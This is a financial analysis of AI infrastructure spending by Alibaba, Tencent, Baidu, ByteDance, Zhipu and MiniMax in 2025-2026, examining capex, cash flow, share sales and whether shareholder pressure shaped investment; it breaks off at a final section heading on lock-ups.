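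Alibaba's spending in yuan is an imprecise measure of how much computing power it added, because part of the increase went to higher prices for the same equipment. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) listed the company's reasons for the September quarter's 60% increase over a year earlier: faster expansion of computing, higher prices for chip components, additional general-purpose processors to run AI agents, and the timing of purchases. Alibaba also cited component prices for the June quarter's increase. Because the timing of purchases affects quarterly totals, the fall from 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter to 50.5 billion in the September quarter may mean little.

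### Quick commerce used up cash too

Alibaba was also spending heavily on *quick commerce*, the delivery of meals, groceries and other goods soon after a customer orders them. It began rolling out its service, Taobao Instant Commerce, at the end of April 2025, two months after the AI pledge. An investor who saw only that free cash flow had turned negative could easily have misjudged whether AI or quick commerce was the cause.

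Alibaba had a free cash outflow of 46.6 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, compared with an inflow of 73.9 billion the year before, a change of 120.5 billion. Operating cash flow fell by 87.3 billion and capex rose by about 33.2 billion, so higher capex explains only about 28% of the change.

Quick commerce was the main cause for much of the year, but it did not account for all of the remaining 72%, because operating cash also pays for researchers and for advertising the Qwen app, Alibaba's consumer chatbot. In the September quarter of 2025, Alibaba's adjusted operating profit fell by 31.5 billion yuan from a year earlier. Profit at its Chinese e-commerce business, which includes quick commerce, fell by 33.8 billion yuan, while profit at the cloud business rose. Free cash flow was positive in the December quarter but lower than a year earlier, and Alibaba's *Announcement of the December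 Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to quick commerce.

The position reversed after March 2026. In the June quarter, operating cash flow rose by 2.3 billion yuan from a year earlier, but free cash flow fell by 25.9 billion because capital spending grew so much. The same thing happened in the September quarter. 第一财经's *阿里最新财报* (2026) reported that advance payments from cloud customers and smaller losses in quick commerce had offset part of the higher spending on infrastructure. By the time Alibaba sold new shares in August 2026, spending on computing accounted for all of the latest decline in its free cash flow.

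Capex also leaves out the cost of developing models and running them for users. The segment that contains Alibaba's model laboratories and AI apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026, compared with 3.4 billion a year earlier, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Alibaba attributed the larger loss to investment in AI capabilities and the rising cost of running the Qwen app.

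### Why the shares rose in May and fell in August

In May 2026 Alibaba reported an adjusted net profit of 86 million yuan for the March quarter, down from 29.8 billion a year earlier, and its shares rose. In August it reported that adjusted profit had recovered to 20.7 billion yuan and cloud growth had accelerated to 45%, but its shares fell sharply four days later.

Alibaba's adjusted operating profit fell by 27.5 billion yuan in the March quarter. It fell by 15.7 billion in Chinese e-commerce and by 17.7 billion in the "All others" segment, which then included the model laboratories and the Qwen app. Improvements elsewhere partly offset these falls. In both areas, Alibaba was choosing to spend money to win users and could later spend less.

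The cloud business did better in the same results, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results*. Its revenue from outside customers grew by 40%, with AI products making up 30% of that revenue, and its adjusted operating profit rose by 57%. The May reaction fits Stein's model if investors treated the fall in profit as temporary and the growth in cloud revenue as lasting. Investors may also have expected worse results, which would have had the same effect on the shares.

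On Monday 24 August Alibaba sold 710 million new shares to pay for chips, AI infrastructure and models. It priced them at HK$112.70 each, 8.4% below Friday's closing price. Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 10.5% before recovering to trade roughly 8.4% down, according to *Alibaba shares slide after US$10.2 billion AI share sale* (Reuters, published by BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Reuters reported that investors were focused on dilution and on whether Alibaba could carry out its plans. Yang Tingwu, a fund manager at Tongheng Investment, doubted that any amount of spending on hardware would help an e-commerce company keep ahead of its rivals in technology.

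### What the placement cost existing shareholders

Alibaba sold 710 million shares at HK$112.70 each, an 8.4% discount that implies a previous close of about HK$123. At that close, it could have raised the same HK$80 billion by selling about 650 million shares. Because of the discount, it sold roughly 60 million more, or 0.3% of the company.

The new shares made up 3.6% of the enlarged total, which implies about 19 billion existing shares, worth HK$2.34 trillion at Friday's close. The value of the company after the sale should have been that sum plus the HK$80 billion:

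(HK$2,340 billion + HK$80 billion) / 19.7 billion shares ≈ HK$122.70

On this calculation, selling shares at a discount should have lowered the price by about 0.3%. If investors had believed Alibaba would waste every dollar it raised, the price should have fallen by 3.6%, to about HK$118.60. It fell by more than twice that, cutting Alibaba's market value by almost HK$200 billion after a share sale of HK$80 billion.

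Dilution therefore cannot account for most of the fall. Investors may have concluded that the whole AI plan would need more cash than they had thought, or that more share sales would follow. They may also have reasoned that managers prefer to sell shares when they consider the price high. Some of the fall may have come from short-term selling by investors who knew that others were buying the same shares for HK$112.70. These explanations are hard to separate without knowing how the market moved that day or how the share price moved over the following weeks.

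Alibaba did not need the money immediately. At the end of June it had 474.5 billion yuan, about $70 billion, in cash and investments it could readily sell. The $10.2 billion from the placement would cover about one and a half quarters of free cash outflow at the June quarter's rate. In July Alibaba paid a dividend of about $2.5 billion, approved by its board in May, which a company short of cash would probably have cancelled before raising money.

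The share price may have influenced the timing. In the June quarter Alibaba bought back 13.4 million shares for $162 million, or about HK$95 each. In August it sold new shares at HK$112.70. The buyback was too small to show that managers planned to buy low and sell high, but they did sell after the price had risen. If the price had been lower, Alibaba would have had to issue more shares to raise the same amount, and it could have waited.

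Other investors were willing to fund more computing if they could buy shares at a discount. The sale attracted $28 billion of orders, almost three times the value of the shares on offer. Sovereign funds and "long-only" investors, who do not bet on falling prices, together placed $6 billion of those orders and were due to receive about 40% of the shares. The placement lowered the price of Alibaba's existing shares, but the company could still raise money.

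### Management's targets

Toby Xu's statements to investors became more cautious over the year. In November 2025 Xu said Alibaba was reinvesting its profits and free cash flow, and that short-term profits would fluctuate. The company also told investors that capex might exceed 380 billion yuan, depending on supply and demand, according to Quartr's *Alibaba Group (BABA) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. In March 2026 Xu expressed confidence in increasing investment. By August Xu's statements included the word "disciplined". In November 2026 Xu said Alibaba would invest prudently according to market conditions, pay attention to its return on capital and try to reach positive free cash flow as soon as possible, as now財經's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* reported.

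Eddie Wu gave investors financial targets against which they can judge Alibaba. Wu has said that AI computing should recover its cost within three years. In November, Wu reaffirmed a target for Alibaba Cloud to earn more than $100 billion in revenue from outside customers by 2030, with a 20% profit margin. Wu also forecast positive cash flow in the second half of 2028.

A three-year payback means that if Alibaba spends 100 yuan on servers, they must bring in about 33 yuan a year after running costs. The payback period alone is a poor guide to what investors earn, which also depends on how long the servers last. If the servers become useless after three years, Alibaba only gets its money back. If they earn 33 yuan a year for four years, the return is about 13% a year, and for five years about 20%.

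Alibaba's accounts allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to recover its capital spending. In the September quarter of 2026, the cloud business's adjusted operating profit was 4.8 billion yuan higher than a year earlier. That profit is after depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on equipment, which uses no cash. Depreciation for the whole group had risen by about 5 billion yuan, judging by the adjusted profit figures from Alibaba and from now財經's *【阿里】上季經調整盈利飆92% 負自由現金流擴大 盤前升4%後轉跌*. If all of that increase came from the cloud business, its profit before depreciation rose by about 10 billion yuan a quarter, or 40 billion a year. At that rate, Alibaba would take about three years to recover the roughly 122 billion yuan of capital spending it made in the year to March 2026.

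This seems to support Wu only if the cost of the model laboratories and apps is left out. Their quarterly loss grew by about 7 billion yuan over the same period. Subtracting that increase leaves an improvement of about 3 billion yuan a quarter and lengthens the payback period to about ten years. Alibaba would reply that the laboratories are a separate long-term investment. But they also use a lot of computing, and if the cloud business charges them for it, part of its profit comes from charges that add to their loss.

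Alibaba's cloud business had revenue of 61 billion yuan in the September quarter, an annual rate of about $36 billion. It would have to grow by about 30% a year to reach the target of $100 billion in 2030. The required growth is higher still, because the $36 billion includes sales to Alibaba's own businesses and the target does not. Wu forecast cloud revenue growth of 30% to 45% for the following year, and growth at the bottom of that range would leave Alibaba behind schedule. The profit margin is closer to its target, having risen from 12% in the June quarter to 14.5% in the September quarter.

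**The date for positive cash flow.** Alibaba had 487.9 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of September 2026, according to Borsa Italiana's *Alibaba*. That includes about 68 billion from the share placement. If Alibaba used about 40 billion yuan of its reserves in each of the seven quarters from October 2026 to June 2028, the average of the last two quarters, it would spend 277 billion in total. It would have more than 200 billion left and would not need to sell more shares.

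But Wu also said that investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. An outflow of 60 billion yuan a quarter would use up 420 billion yuan, nearly all of the reserves, before counting dividends or debt repayments. Alibaba would then probably borrow or sell shares again long before the reserves ran out, so shareholders who lost money on the August placement have good reason to care about the 2028 date.

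None of these targets is binding. Wu can miss the 2030 revenue target without penalty, and it will take three years to fully judge the payback on servers bought today. The cash-flow target is the easiest to check because Alibaba reports cash flow every quarter, and a miss would be public by early 2029.

### The possible cut to the 20-gigawatt goal

Alibaba's long-term goal was to have data centres that could together draw 20 gigawatts of electricity at once. On the results call of 19 November 2026, Wu said that changing policies on computing in many regions would affect Alibaba's plans for data centres in China and abroad. 饶 reported that, on a preliminary assessment, the company might lower both its long-term computing goal and its overall investment plan. Wu also blamed new export controls on computing for uncertainty about supplies and about the following year's products and services.

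Several details fit this explanation. Wu linked the export controls to the forecast of slower cloud growth, as one would expect if Alibaba could not get enough chips to meet customer demand. A company that cut investment only to please shareholders would have little reason to lower its sales forecast at the same time. Wu also expected cash flow to improve as T-Head, Alibaba's own chip designer, supplied more computing in 2027 and 2028.

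The timing of the spending supports the same conclusion. Investors who dislike cash outflows would want cuts soon, but Wu told them the heaviest investment was still to come, and the possible reduction applied to the later part of the plan.

Investors also seem to have mattered. Alibaba's shares had fallen by nearly half during the year, and the price had dropped from 19.6 times yearly earnings to 9.2 times, according to METROHK's *阿里半年收入增9%，盈利實質跌7%* (2026). The two falls are about the same size, so most of the drop came from investors paying less for each yuan of profit. Raising the same amount through another placement would therefore dilute existing owners much more than it would have at the start of the year. Export controls can explain why Alibaba would buy fewer chips, but not why Xu began to stress return on capital or why Wu gave a date for positive cash flow.

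Lowering a long-term goal is also a convenient concession to shareholders because Alibaba can do it without cancelling anything, whereas it has probably already ordered much of the equipment for the coming year. Wu kept the $100 billion revenue target while warning that the computing goal might fall. Either Alibaba expects to earn more from each gigawatt, or the original goal included more capacity than the revenue target needed, in which case Wu could give some of it up without lowering the revenue target.

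Alibaba's share price moves on 19 November are weak evidence of how investors judged the cut. Its Hong Kong shares fell by more than 5% that day, but this was before the company published its results, and the Hang Seng index fell by about 2% in the same session. In the United States, the shares rose by more than 4% before the market opened and then turned down. The rise was probably a response to the written results, since Wu spoke about the cut on the call that followed. Adjusted profit had also missed analysts' forecast of 26.6 billion yuan by a wide margin, which alone could have caused the later fall.

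Export controls better explain the possible cut, while investor pressure better explains the promises that came with it. ByteDance, a private company, has to buy chips under the same export controls but has no daily share price. If it also lowered its long-term plans for the same reason, Wu's account would look stronger. If T-Head could supply enough chips in 2028 and Alibaba still kept the lower goal, export controls would no longer explain the decision.

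### Was the pledge a message to investors?

The timing of Alibaba's original pledge suggests that it had investors in mind. When it published its results in February 2025, it said that it planned to invest in AI and cloud computing but gave no figure, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Alibaba to invest more than US$52b in AI over next three years* (2025). Its Hong Kong shares rose by 14% that Friday, and the following Monday it announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan over three years. A budget of that length usually takes more than a weekend to prepare, so Alibaba probably already had the figure and chose when to publish it.

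Alibaba labelled the announcement voluntary, and no rule obviously required it. It came with a legal warning that the company had no general duty to update the plan. Alibaba also compared the sum with its spending over the previous ten years, which made it sound impressive but gave investors no information about what the new money would earn. All this fits the "catering" to investors that Polk and Sapienza describe.

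Investors may not have been the main audience for the pledge. Alibaba could have wanted to show the government that it supported national goals. The pledge came a week after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma was seen meeting President Xi Jinping, according to Fortune's *Alibaba pledges over $50 billion in new AI and cloud investment* (2025). EqualOcean's *Alibaba Announces CNY 380 Bn Investment in Cloud and AI* linked the pledge to a recent government symposium on private enterprise and called it the largest such investment by a Chinese private enterprise. An unlisted company with the same political concerns might have made the same pledge.

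Customer demand explains the spending itself better than either audience does. When Alibaba made the promise, cloud revenue from outside customers was growing by 11% a year, although AI products were growing much faster. Growth in that outside revenue had reached 64% by the September quarter of 2026. Quarterly revenue from AI-related products rose from 9.0 billion yuan in the March quarter to 17.9 billion in the September quarter. Customers were also paying for cloud services in advance, which they would have had little reason to do if computing capacity were plentiful.

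Alibaba also kept spending after investors became less enthusiastic. Its capex in the June and September quarters of 2026 was 75% and 60% higher than a year earlier, in a year when its shares lost nearly half their value. This suggests that Alibaba wasn't investing mainly to support its share price, because capex should then have fallen when the price did. The evidence is imperfect, since some of the equipment must have been ordered before the shares fell. But Alibaba also sought another HK$80 billion from the market when it could have slowed its spending and still kept its promise.

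Demand for Alibaba's cloud services depends partly on the stock market. Alibaba said its cloud growth came partly from AI laboratories that needed computing to train and run their models, as well as from carmakers, banks and other businesses. Many AI laboratories lose money and pay for computing with funds from investors. If share prices fell far enough to stop them raising money, Alibaba would lose some of the customers it is building data centres for, even if its own shareholders still supported the spending.

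## Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance: AI spending under different owners

In the September quarter of 2026, Tencent recorded 81.4 billion yuan of capex, more than in the whole of 2025. Its shares fell by about 6% the day after it published the results. Tencent's shareholders, unlike those of Alibaba and Baidu, have the votes to remove its directors, so they should have more influence over its spending. ByteDance has no public shareholders, so it should spend a larger share of its revenue than Tencent does if public shareholders hold spending down, and a smaller share if they push it up.

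### Tencent's spending by quarter

Amounts in the table are in billions of yuan, except buybacks, which are in billions of Hong Kong dollars. Tencent's free cash flow is its operating cash flow minus payments for capex, media content and leases.

| Quarter | Capex | Free cash flow | Buybacks (HK$) | What management said about spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19.1 | +43.0 | 19.4 | – |
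| September 2025 | 13.0 | +58.5 | 21.1 | 2025 capex would miss earlier guidance because of chip supply |
| December 2025 | about 19 | +34.0 | about 22 | Capex would rise in 2026; buybacks might fall |
| March 2026 | 31.9 | about +60 | – | – |
| June 2026 | 52.8 | −13.8 | 16.9 | AI spending would rise again in the second half |
| September 2026 | 81.4 | −69.1 | 7.0 | No ceiling and no payback date |

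Two of these figures are estimates. Capex for the December quarter is the year's total of about 79 billion yuan minus capex for the first nine months. Free cash flow for the March quarter starts from operating cash flow of about 101 billion yuan and assumes that Tencent paid for its capex in the same quarter. Payments often come earlier or later. In the December quarter, Tencent paid out 22.4 billion yuan, according to GMT8 Press' *In the fourth quarter of 2025, capital expenditure was 22.4 billion yuan* (2026).

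Capex alone understates Tencent's spending on computing. Tencent (2026) explained that its operating cash flow in the June quarter included large advance payments for computing, and that free cash flow would have been positive 37.6 billion yuan without them. In the September quarter, free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan but would have been positive 16.9 billion without such payments, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). Tencent therefore prepaid about 86 billion yuan in that quarter, on top of the 65.1 billion it paid for capex. Together these payments equalled 73% of that quarter's revenue.

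Tencent's new AI products, such as its Hy models and its office assistant WorkBuddy, also reduce its profit. They lowered adjusted operating profit by 10.5 billion yuan in the June quarter and 15.2 billion in the September quarter. Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on such products in 2025 and planned to more than double that in 2026, according to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans): Sees clear opportunity to ramp up AI investment* (2026).

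Most of the cost of the new equipment has not yet appeared on the income statement. Tencent's depreciation of equipment and buildings rose from 7.3 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2025 to 12.0 billion a year later, according to its results announcement for that quarter. Its capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 was 166 billion yuan. If all of that went on equipment that lasts five years, depreciation on it would be about 8 billion yuan a quarter, or 12% of the September quarter's adjusted operating profit. Investors who looked ahead had reason to value the shares lower even though current profit had fallen only slightly.

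### Investors first wanted more spending, then less

In November 2025 Tencent reported that its quarterly capex had fallen 24% from a year earlier. Citigroup's analysts wrote that capex was "the only possible disappointment" in otherwise strong results, according to iTiger's *Tencent Posts Strong Profit, Revenue Growth on Game Demand, AI Push*. Tencent's shares had reached HK$683 in October, their highest price in almost three years.

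Investor sentiment had changed by March 2026. Tencent's shares fell by nearly 7% after it announced higher AI spending and signalled fewer buybacks, according to Particle.news' automated summary, *Tencent to Double AI Spending to 36 Billion Yuan*. In August Tencent reported capital expenditure of 52.8 billion yuan for the June quarter, compared with the roughly 32 billion analysts had expected, and its shares opened more than 3% lower.

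Analysts disagreed about whether the money would earn a return. Now財經台's *【專家分析】AI業務陷泥沼騰訊暫難有運行* (2026) reported that at least three banks cut their target prices after the August results. Morgan Stanley lowered its target by 15%, while Citigroup raised its target to HK$765, about 70% above the market price. Jason Chan, a strategist at East Asia Securities, doubted that WorkBuddy could earn much, because many of its users paid nothing and it would lose customers in a crowded market if it raised prices.

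The November results brought the largest surprise, with Tencent reporting capex about 26 billion yuan above the 55.4 billion yuan analysts had forecast, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯利润被AI投入压住* (2026). 东方财富网's *腾讯控股港股跌6%创两年多新低 AI投入拖累利润* (2026) reported that the next morning the shares were down 6.1% at HK$350, their lowest since August 2024, while the Hang Seng Tech index was down about 2.5%. The abnormal return was therefore roughly minus 3.6%. The true figure may be somewhat more negative, because Tencent is a big part of the index.

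Tencent reported other bad news that day besides its capex. Revenue of 207.3 billion yuan was about 3 billion below forecasts, and operating profit of 59.1 billion was more than 7 billion below, according to 金融界's *腾讯：Q3营收低于预期，调整后净利同比下降6%* (2026). Revenue from games outside China fell by 9%. Even excluding the new AI products, growth in adjusted operating profit slowed from 19% in the June quarter to 8%.

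AI spending was not the only cause of the 40% fall in Tencent's shares between January and mid-November. Mainland investors bought a net HK$440 billion of Hong Kong shares in the first nine months of 2026, compared with HK$1.4 trillion in all of 2025, according to 华尔街见闻's *腾讯股价创一年新低* (2026). Liu Gang, an analyst at the investment bank CICC, thought that Hong Kong's large internet companies had fallen behind unlisted rivals in AI investment, models and revenue, which would imply that Tencent had spent too little.

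Tencent's capex was low in late 2025, when investors wanted more, and higher a year later. This is the opposite of what we would expect if it were catering to them.

### Did Tencent cut buybacks to pay for chips?

In March 2026, Tencent told investors that it would buy back fewer shares that year to help pay for new AI products, according to The Star's *Tencent to double AI spending after 13% growth* (2026). It spent about HK$7.0 billion on buybacks in the September quarter, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：三季度回购1586.76万股，耗资约70亿港元* (2026), a third of what it had spent a year earlier.

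Cutting buybacks saved Tencent only HK$14 billion, or about 12 billion yuan, in a quarter when it paid 151 billion yuan for equipment and advance purchases of computing. Even the HK$80 billion it spent on buybacks in all of 2025 would not have covered its capital expenditure for the September quarter.

Most of the money came from reserves and borrowing. At the end of March 2026, Tencent had 147 billion yuan more in cash and deposits than it owed in loans and notes. By the end of September, it owed 14 billion yuan more than it had. In October, it agreed to sell dollar notes worth $1.8 billion and yuan notes worth 26 billion yuan. It said only that the money was for general corporate purposes, although many investors assumed it was for AI.

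Tencent also raised its yearly dividend by 18%, to HK$5.30 a share, or about HK$48 billion in total. The increase suggests that Tencent did not have to choose between buying chips and paying shareholders.

Tencent bought back shares on almost every trading day from mid-May to late June 2026 as their price fell, according to The Business Times' *Tencent ramps up buybacks as share rout wipes out US$309 billion* (2026). It then bought fewer, although the shares were no more expensive. In the September quarter it bought 15.9 million shares at an average of about HK$441, compared with 35.4 million at about HK$596 a year earlier. Managers whose main aim was to support the share price would have bought more when it was low. The most likely explanation is that Tencent tried to support its shares in May and June, until it needed far more cash for computing.

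### Chip supply as a rival explanation

A company can spend only as much on chips as suppliers can deliver:

actual spending = the smaller of what the company wants to spend and what it can buy

Suppose Tencent wanted to spend 30 billion yuan in a quarter but could find only 13 billion yuan's worth of suitable equipment. If shareholders persuaded it to raise its planned spending to 40 billion, or cut it to 20 billion, it would still spend 13 billion. Spending during a shortage is therefore almost no evidence of how much influence shareholders have.

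In late 2025, Tencent told investors that its capex for the year would be lower than planned because of AI chip availability, but that its strategy had not changed, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. The shortage was mainly domestic. Chip supply limited Tencent's growth in mainland China, while abroad the company was still using Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*.

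Tencent's later actions support its explanation that there was a shortage, though a company that had become wary of spending might offer the same one. In August 2026 management said that AI capex would rise further in the second half as more Chinese-designed chips became available, according to another automated summary, SentiSense's *Tencent Posts Q2 Revenue Growth, But AI Spending Drives Earnings Miss*. Capex then rose by 54% in a single quarter, while the share price was falling. The advance payments are also consistent with a shortage, since a buyer has little reason to pay 86 billion yuan early for something it can easily get later.

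Chip supply explains the timing of the spending better than its size. More chips allowed Tencent to spend 81.4 billion yuan in a quarter, but managers worried about shareholders' reaction could still have bought fewer. Higher prices for memory and other components also raised the total, as they did at Alibaba, so part of the increase did not add computing capacity.

### Baidu's chip unit

Baidu could not match this spending even if its shareholders wanted it to. Tencent's capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded Baidu's entire 2024 revenue of 133 billion yuan.

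Baidu owns a chip designer, Kunlunxin, which applied confidentially on 1 January 2026 to list in Hong Kong. Baidu would keep Kunlunxin as a subsidiary under the plan. Baidu's Hong Kong shares rose about 9% on the next trading day, although technology shares generally rose that day too.

A separate listing would let Kunlunxin raise money without Baidu issuing new shares. It would also set a market price for a business whose value investors may overlook inside a company that earns its money mainly from search advertising. The stock market seems to have shaped this plan, which makes little sense without public investors who might value Kunlunxin more highly on its own. The listing would affect how Baidu pays for chip development, but Baidu might have spent the same amount without it.

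### ByteDance's plans and how it pays for them

ByteDance's capex figures come from people who spoke to reporters, and the company can change its plans without telling anyone. By May 2026 it had raised its budget for the year by at least 25%, according to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026). It was also giving Chinese chips a larger share of the budget, partly to reduce geopolitical risk and partly because Beijing wanted it to. *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) reported that by September ByteDance was discussing up to $70 billion for 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, and perhaps $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stayed good.

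ByteDance funds much of its AI spending from its existing businesses. Its net profit for the first half of 2026 fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion because of that spending, while revenue rose about 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

ByteDance has also borrowed $29.6 billion. It had planned to borrow $20 billion, but banks offered more than $30 billion. ByteDance can extend the three-year loan to five years. The initial interest rate is 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for dollar loans, compared with 0.85 points above it on earlier offshore borrowing. The loan is for general corporate purposes, so it need not all go to AI. 丁 also reported that ByteDance had raised $6 billion by selling Moonton, its main games business.

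A bank that lends to ByteDance cares mainly about whether the advertising business can repay the loan because, unlike a shareholder, it gains nothing more if the company's AI models succeed. ByteDance's profit could fall a long way before repayment came into doubt. Tencent's noteholders have much the same interests. Unlike Alibaba, neither company sold new shares to pay for its chips in 2026.

ByteDance has a share price of a kind because it offers to buy back shares from staff and investors. The company chooses the price and the date, and each holder decides whether to sell. At the $400 billion valuation in its November 2026 offer, $6 billion would buy 1.5% of the shares. If the company were worth the $600 billion that private trading in June suggested, those shares would be worth $9 billion, and the remaining owners would gain the $3 billion difference.

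ByteDance therefore benefits from a low share price when it buys shares, while a listed company selling shares benefits from a high one. However, ByteDance can't set the price too low, because engineers paid in shares would see their pay lose value. It shares some of a listed company's concern for its valuation, but only has to address it when it makes an offer, so its employees would not immediately see a fall like Tencent's in November.

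### Capex as a share of revenue

*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's technology giants have together doubled their AI spending to $139 billion. The table compares three of them for January to June 2026, in billions of yuan.

| Company | Status | Revenue | Capex | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed | about 510 | about 94 | about 18% |
| Tencent | Listed | 401 | 85 | 21% |
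| ByteDance | Private | about 800 | about 155 to 235 | 19% to 29% |

ByteDance's revenue is calculated from its profit of $20 billion and net profit margin of about 16.7%, both reported in 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). Its first-half capex is given as a range because the $70 billion figure covers the whole year. The range assumes that ByteDance spent between about a third and about half of that amount in the first half. Those are the shares of 2026 capex that Tencent and Alibaba, respectively, will have spent in the first half if their December quarters match their September quarters.

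On these figures, ByteDance spent about the same share of its revenue as the two listed companies, and possibly much more. But $70 billion is the upper end of a plan it was still discussing in September. ByteDance would have had to spend about $25 billion in six months to match Tencent's 21% of revenue.

A high figure for ByteDance would show that a company doesn't need a stock market listing to spend heavily on AI. A listing could still have an effect, because Tencent might have spent even more as a private company. Spending also varies among listed companies. In the September quarter, Tencent's capex rose to 39% of revenue, while Alibaba's stayed at about 19%. Part of that gap comes from Alibaba's high-revenue, low-margin retail business. The ratio also leaves out advance payments and rented computing, which would raise Tencent's figure.

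Profit margins partly support the idea that a listing delays spending. ByteDance's net margin fell from roughly 23% in the first half of 2025 to 16.7% a year later, while Tencent's adjusted net margin stayed at 34%. Managers who answer to public shareholders might well protect profit for longer. But a chip shortage in mainland China could also have caused the delay. Tencent's margin then fell to 32% in the September quarter, from 37% a year earlier, once it could get more chips. ByteDance earns more than 30% of its revenue abroad and may find it easier to use foreign chips there.

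A large, profitable business seems to matter more for AI spending than a stock market listing. Tencent, which is listed, can draw on income from games and advertising, and ByteDance, which is private, can draw on advertising and online shopping. DeepSeek is also private but has no such business, and its founder has said it cannot afford to train the largest models.

Spending in 2027 should be a better test of the effect of shareholder pressure if Chinese chipmakers can supply enough chips by then. The brokerage Guosen Securities expects Tencent to keep investing heavily throughout 2027 and has cut its forecast of Tencent's adjusted profit for that year by 9%. If Tencent slowed its spending while its shares were weak and chips were plentiful, and ByteDance went on to spend $100 billion, shareholder pressure would be a much more convincing explanation than it was in 2026.

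## Zhipu and MiniMax: share sales, losses and prices after listing

Zhipu and MiniMax have no games or advertising business to pay for their computing, so they depend on investors for cash. Between July and September 2026 Zhipu raised about HK$70.6 billion from shares and bonds, and MiniMax raised HK$16 billion. The amount investors would pay for a Zhipu share changed quickly, from HK$2,980 briefly on 22 June to HK$329.40 on 24 November, according to 钛媒体's *港股大模型股高开低走，智谱震幅近20%*.

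### Losses that use no cash

MiniMax reported a loss of 12.76 billion yuan for 2025, on revenue of 539 million yuan. Excluding changes in the value of certain financial liabilities, the loss was 1.92 billion yuan, China Daily reported. About 85% of the reported loss therefore came from those changes, which used no cash.

Start-ups usually raise money by selling preferred shares, which often give investors a right to their money back if the company fails to list by an agreed date. Accounting rules can treat such shares as a debt, which the company must restate at its current value. If an investor pays 100 million yuan for preferred shares that are worth 300 million a year later, the company records a loss of 200 million, although it has paid out no money. The faster its valuation rises, the larger its reported loss. When the company lists, the preferred shares normally become ordinary shares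 and these losses stop.

The table compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, before the companies listed. Zhipu's figures are in millions of yuan and MiniMax's in millions of dollars. Some 2025 figures are calculated from growth rates. Adjusted loss excludes changes in the value of financial instruments, share-based pay and some other items.

| | Zhipu, first half 2025 | Zhipu, first half 2026 | MiniMax, first half 2025 | MiniMax, first half 2026 |
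|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 | 30 | 117 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 26% | 12% | 18% |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 | 124 | 297 |
| Reported loss | 2,357 | 2,072 | 402 | 358 |
| Adjusted loss | about 1,750 | 1,964 | 139 | 293 |

Both companies' reported losses shrank, but their adjusted losses grew, by 12% at Zhipu and 111% at MiniMax. Headlines about smaller losses, such as Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026), are therefore weak evidence that either business was closer to profit.

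Adjusted loss leaves out pay in shares, which is a real cost to the existing owners. Zhipu's operating loss was larger, at 2.15 billion yuan. At the end of November its staff held awards of about 1.2 million shares that had not yet vested, according to *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*. Those shares would have been worth HK$1.4 billion at the end-August price, but only about HK$400 million at the 24 November price. Even so, awards of only 9,004 shares lapsed during November, so there was no sign yet that many staff were leaving and giving up their shares.

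### Revenue and research after listing

Zhipu's revenue rose by 132% in 2025, to 724 million yuan, according to Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it was about five times as high as a year earlier. Almost all the growth came from Zhipu's API, which lets customers' software use its models. API revenue rose from about 29 million yuan to 825 million. Customers pay for each token (piece of text) the models process, and coding tools use a great many.

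Because of this change, Zhipu's gross margin fell even though its API became more profitable. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Zhipu used to earn most of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers, a business with a much higher margin than the API. The API's margin rose from −0.4% to 24.6%, according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), but that was still low enough to pull down the company's average.

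Zhipu's gross profit rose by about 156 million yuan, too little to cover the increase of about 536 million yuan in its research and development spending.

MiniMax changed in a similar way. 卜 reported in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* that sales to developers and businesses rose to 63% of revenue, from 30% a year earlier. Revenue from consumer products, such as the video app Hailuo, doubled but fell to 37% of the total.

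MiniMax's research spending rose by 139% and Zhipu's by 34%. The companies listed one day apart, so having public shareholders cannot by itself explain the difference. MiniMax started from a much lower level, and its spending of $297 million (about 2 billion yuan) nearly matched Zhipu's.

Zhipu's spending on computing seems to have roughly doubled. According to 信報's *智譜半年虧損輕微收窄至20億人民幣*, the company said that API revenue per yuan spent on computing, including both training and daily use, had risen about 14-fold. API revenue itself rose 28-fold, about twice as much.

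Zhipu spent less than analysts had expected. They forecast first-half revenue of 1.35 billion yuan and an operating loss of 2.93 billion, according to 金融界's *智谱上半年营收9.539亿元 同比增长约400%* (2026). Revenue was 29% below the forecast, and the loss was 27% smaller. Its operating expenses, excluding the cost of sales, were about 2.4 billion yuan, compared with the roughly 3.3 billion that the forecasts implied. Investors' high expectations had not yet raised its spending to that level, perhaps because it could not get enough computing power.

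These accounts end on 30 June, before either company's large share sales. The second-half accounts, due by the end of March 2027, will be the first to show whether the new money led the companies to spend more.

### The end of the lock-ups

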